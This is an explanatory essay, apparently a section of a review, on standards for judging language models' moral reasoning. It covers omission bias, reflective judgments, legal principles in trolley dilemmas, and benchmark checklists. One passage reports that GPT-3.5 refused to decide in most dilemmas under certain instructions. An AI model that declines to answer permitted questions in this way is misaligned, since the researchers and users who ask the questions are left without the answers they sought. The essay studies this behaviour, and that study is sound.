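One of Engel and colleagues' dilemmas is about a surgeon with five dying patients who each need a different organ. A healthy woman is in the hospital for routine tests, and her organs would save all five. If letting someone die were as bad as killing someone, the surgeon should kill her for her organs. Most people are sure he shouldn't. Many philosophers conclude that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save, and on this view people are right to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions.

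Suppose that a disease kills ten in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine prevents it but kills five in 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine because she couldn't bear to cause her child's death doubles the child's risk. The main objection to the surgeon's plan, that it uses one person to save others, doesn't apply here because the same child faces either danger. The argument that people are more responsible for what they do than for what a disease does is much weaker for a parent than for a stranger, because parents also have a duty to protect their children.

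The same preference for inaction therefore seems right in the surgeon's case and wrong in the parent's. A researcher who averages over both kinds of story can't tell whether a model that matches people has matched a sound principle or a mistake. Reporting the two kinds separately would help.

Part of the models' preference for inaction has little support from either side of this debate. Cheung and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would have broken no moral rule. Neither a stronger duty not to kill nor the goal of matching human judgment can justify that difference.

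### Judgments people keep after reflection

Researchers could keep human judgment as the standard but use the judgments people still hold after considering the relevant comparisons and arguments. This would remove slips in judgment while leaving the choice of values to people. For outcomes, researchers would use the judgments people make when they see both endings of the same story.

The judgment people reach on reflection depends on how they are asked to reflect. Engel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found it less permissible to divert a trolley with a lever if they also read about pushing a man off a footbridge. It isn't obvious whether the judgment made with or without the footbridge case is the considered one. The comparison may have helped people see something wrong with pulling the lever, or their disgust at the push may have affected how they judged the lever.

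People may also still disagree after reflection, or accept an argument and then return to their old view. Nagel observes that judgments based on outcomes can seem irrational while we think about them, then return once the argument ends. When asked directly, Aiyer and colleagues' participants mostly endorsed counting the outcome. A researcher who wants to use considered judgments should therefore decide beforehand which comparisons to show and which question to ask, and accept that some disagreements will remain.

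### Following the law

The law has an advantage over surveys because legislatures and courts have procedures for settling disagreements. Engel and colleagues tested whether instructions could make models follow a legal principle. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 dilemmas in which intervening would sacrifice some people to save others. The human answers came from earlier experiments and a website of trolley problems. On average, people chose to intervene 52 percent of the time and the models 64 percent.

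The researchers then added one of three instructions. The strictest was based on German constitutional law, under which human dignity rules out trading some lives for others. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on this principle when it struck down a law that let the government shoot down hijacked planes. The table shows how often the two later models intervened, in percent:

| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
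|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 76 |
| Human dignity forbids trading lives | 70 | 13 |
| Dignity matters but allows balancing | 89 | 73 |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87 | 82 |

The strict instruction changed o3-mini's decisions greatly but GPT-4's only a little. GPT-3.5 refused to decide in 69 percent of cases under the strict instruction and in 80 percent when told to balance.

Engel and colleagues conclude that o3-mini ignores the instruction to balance. Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because the instruction doesn't specify how any dilemma should be resolved. A model that balanced carefully and usually favored the larger number could also intervene 73 percent of the time. A clearer test would use cases that a court has already decided by balancing.

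GPT-4 also took the healthy woman's organs almost every time, even under the strict instruction. The wording may be partly responsible. To make all the dilemmas comparable, the researchers added a line to those without a trolley, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." That example describes the surgery as pulling a lever and doesn't mention the woman. All three models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as a guide to how well current models follow such instructions.

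The law is also limited as a standard for moral judgment because it varies between countries and over time. In 1842, an American court accepted that overwhelming danger could justify killing an innocent person, but in 1884 an English court refused to excuse shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy to survive. Laws also differ in how they treat luck. American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for American states, recommends the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

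Legislators may also have practical reasons for a rule. According to *Moral Luck*, concern for deterrence and privacy can justify lighter sentences for failed attempts, even if those who fail are just as blameworthy as those who succeed. And statutes don't cover most everyday wrongs, such as Nina's silence about a wrong price. The law is therefore a good standard for a model acting in a role the law regulates, but a poor one for judging moral opinions in general.

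### Sound reasons instead of matching verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues want to use the standard people apply to each other in a society where they disagree, instead of searching for correct verdicts. They call an agent reasonable if its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. People can cooperate with such an agent without sharing its views, because they can predict how it will respond to reasons.

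The reasons a model gives for a verdict must be the ones that produced it. A model can generate a persuasive defense of either verdict on the two drivers, and Snoswell and colleagues found no study that checked whether a model's justification was the actual basis for its verdict. Factorial experiments offer a partial check. If a model's stated reason is that luck is irrelevant to blame, but its blame ratings rise whenever the van hits someone, that reason doesn't fully explain the ratings.

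*Discerning What Matters* tested the quality of reasoning directly. For each story, six models and a group of ordinary people listed the morally relevant facts, said how important each was and why, reached a conclusion, and named anything else they would want to know. Almost 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. On twelve published stories, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and every model did better on at least one.

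The second experiment used the twelve new stories with irrelevant details mixed in. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek did worse than people at finding the relevant facts. The difference was modest even for Claude, which did worst. Its score means judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41 percent of the time.

The irrelevant details may have caused the change, but the stories, the people who answered and the people who judged also changed. In both experiments, the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only the first answer from each model, which favored the humans.

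A deeper problem is that ordinary people judged the reasoning. They rated answers from professional philosophers no higher than answers from the public. Either the philosophers reasoned no better about these stories, or the judges couldn't recognize better reasoning. If they couldn't, the test still measures popular opinion, but of arguments rather than verdicts.

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses experts instead. Philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and leading models' essays earned only about 60 to 75 percent of the available score. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this underrates the models. Lazar had earlier helped make the pessimistic case as a co-author of *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*.

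They first asked models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had done:

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its checklist (%) | Score of its essays (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |

The models can evidently list many considerations that they leave out of their essays, as a human writer might. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models contain nearly as much information about ethics as large ones, or writing checklists is too easy to show the difference.

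Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' points were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. They had GPT-5.4 propose broader versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro review them. This changed 44 percent of the points and raised the average essay score from 70.9 to 89.3, though some increase was to be expected because broader points are easier to satisfy. On the new checklists, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2, which suggests that the checklists no longer distinguish good analyses from adequate ones. The reply makes a good case that the original scores were too low, but it doesn't establish how well the models reason. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no humans wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows whether 70 percent is a poor result.

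A model can also mention a consideration without giving it the right weight. It could earn credit on a checklist for mentioning the driver's carelessness, the skipped brake check and the injured child, yet base its judgment entirely on the injury. Checklists can show that a model noticed a factor, but a researcher still has to vary the factor to see how it affects the model's judgment.

### An answer that flips and a smaller weight on luck

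The choice of standard matters for only some differences between models and people. It hardly matters when a model contradicts itself. Suppose the manager asks a model whether the two drivers should get the same penalty, and it says no. Asked in a new conversation whether they should get different penalties, it says no again, as a model biased towards "no" might. The choice does matter when a model answers consistently but gives luck less weight than people do, blaming the two drivers almost equally.

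| Standard | "No" to both questions | Less weight on luck |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's answers | Wrong, unless people contradict themselves in the same way | Wrong |
| What people believe after reflection | Wrong, since nobody would knowingly keep both answers | Probably right for blame, unclear for punishment |
| The law | Wrong, since the same facts can't require both | Depends on the country and the offence |
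| Sound reasons | Wrong, since no reason supports both answers | Acceptable if the model can defend it and applies it consistently |

The first model's inconsistency has no good justification. Cheung and colleagues found that people's answers also shift with the wording, but much less, so even a model meant only to imitate people should not flip this often. The model might favor neither penalty, in which case either would be acceptable, but then whoever words the question decides what happens to the driver.

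The second model's behavior is defensible only if the story specifies how likely an accident was and what precautions each driver took. Otherwise, the accident is evidence that the van involved had worse brakes, and the model should take that into account.

Giving luck *more* weight than people do, as at least some models did in 2023, is harder to defend. It leads to bad predictions, and when people reconsider their judgments of blame by comparing the good and bad outcomes, they mostly give luck less weight.
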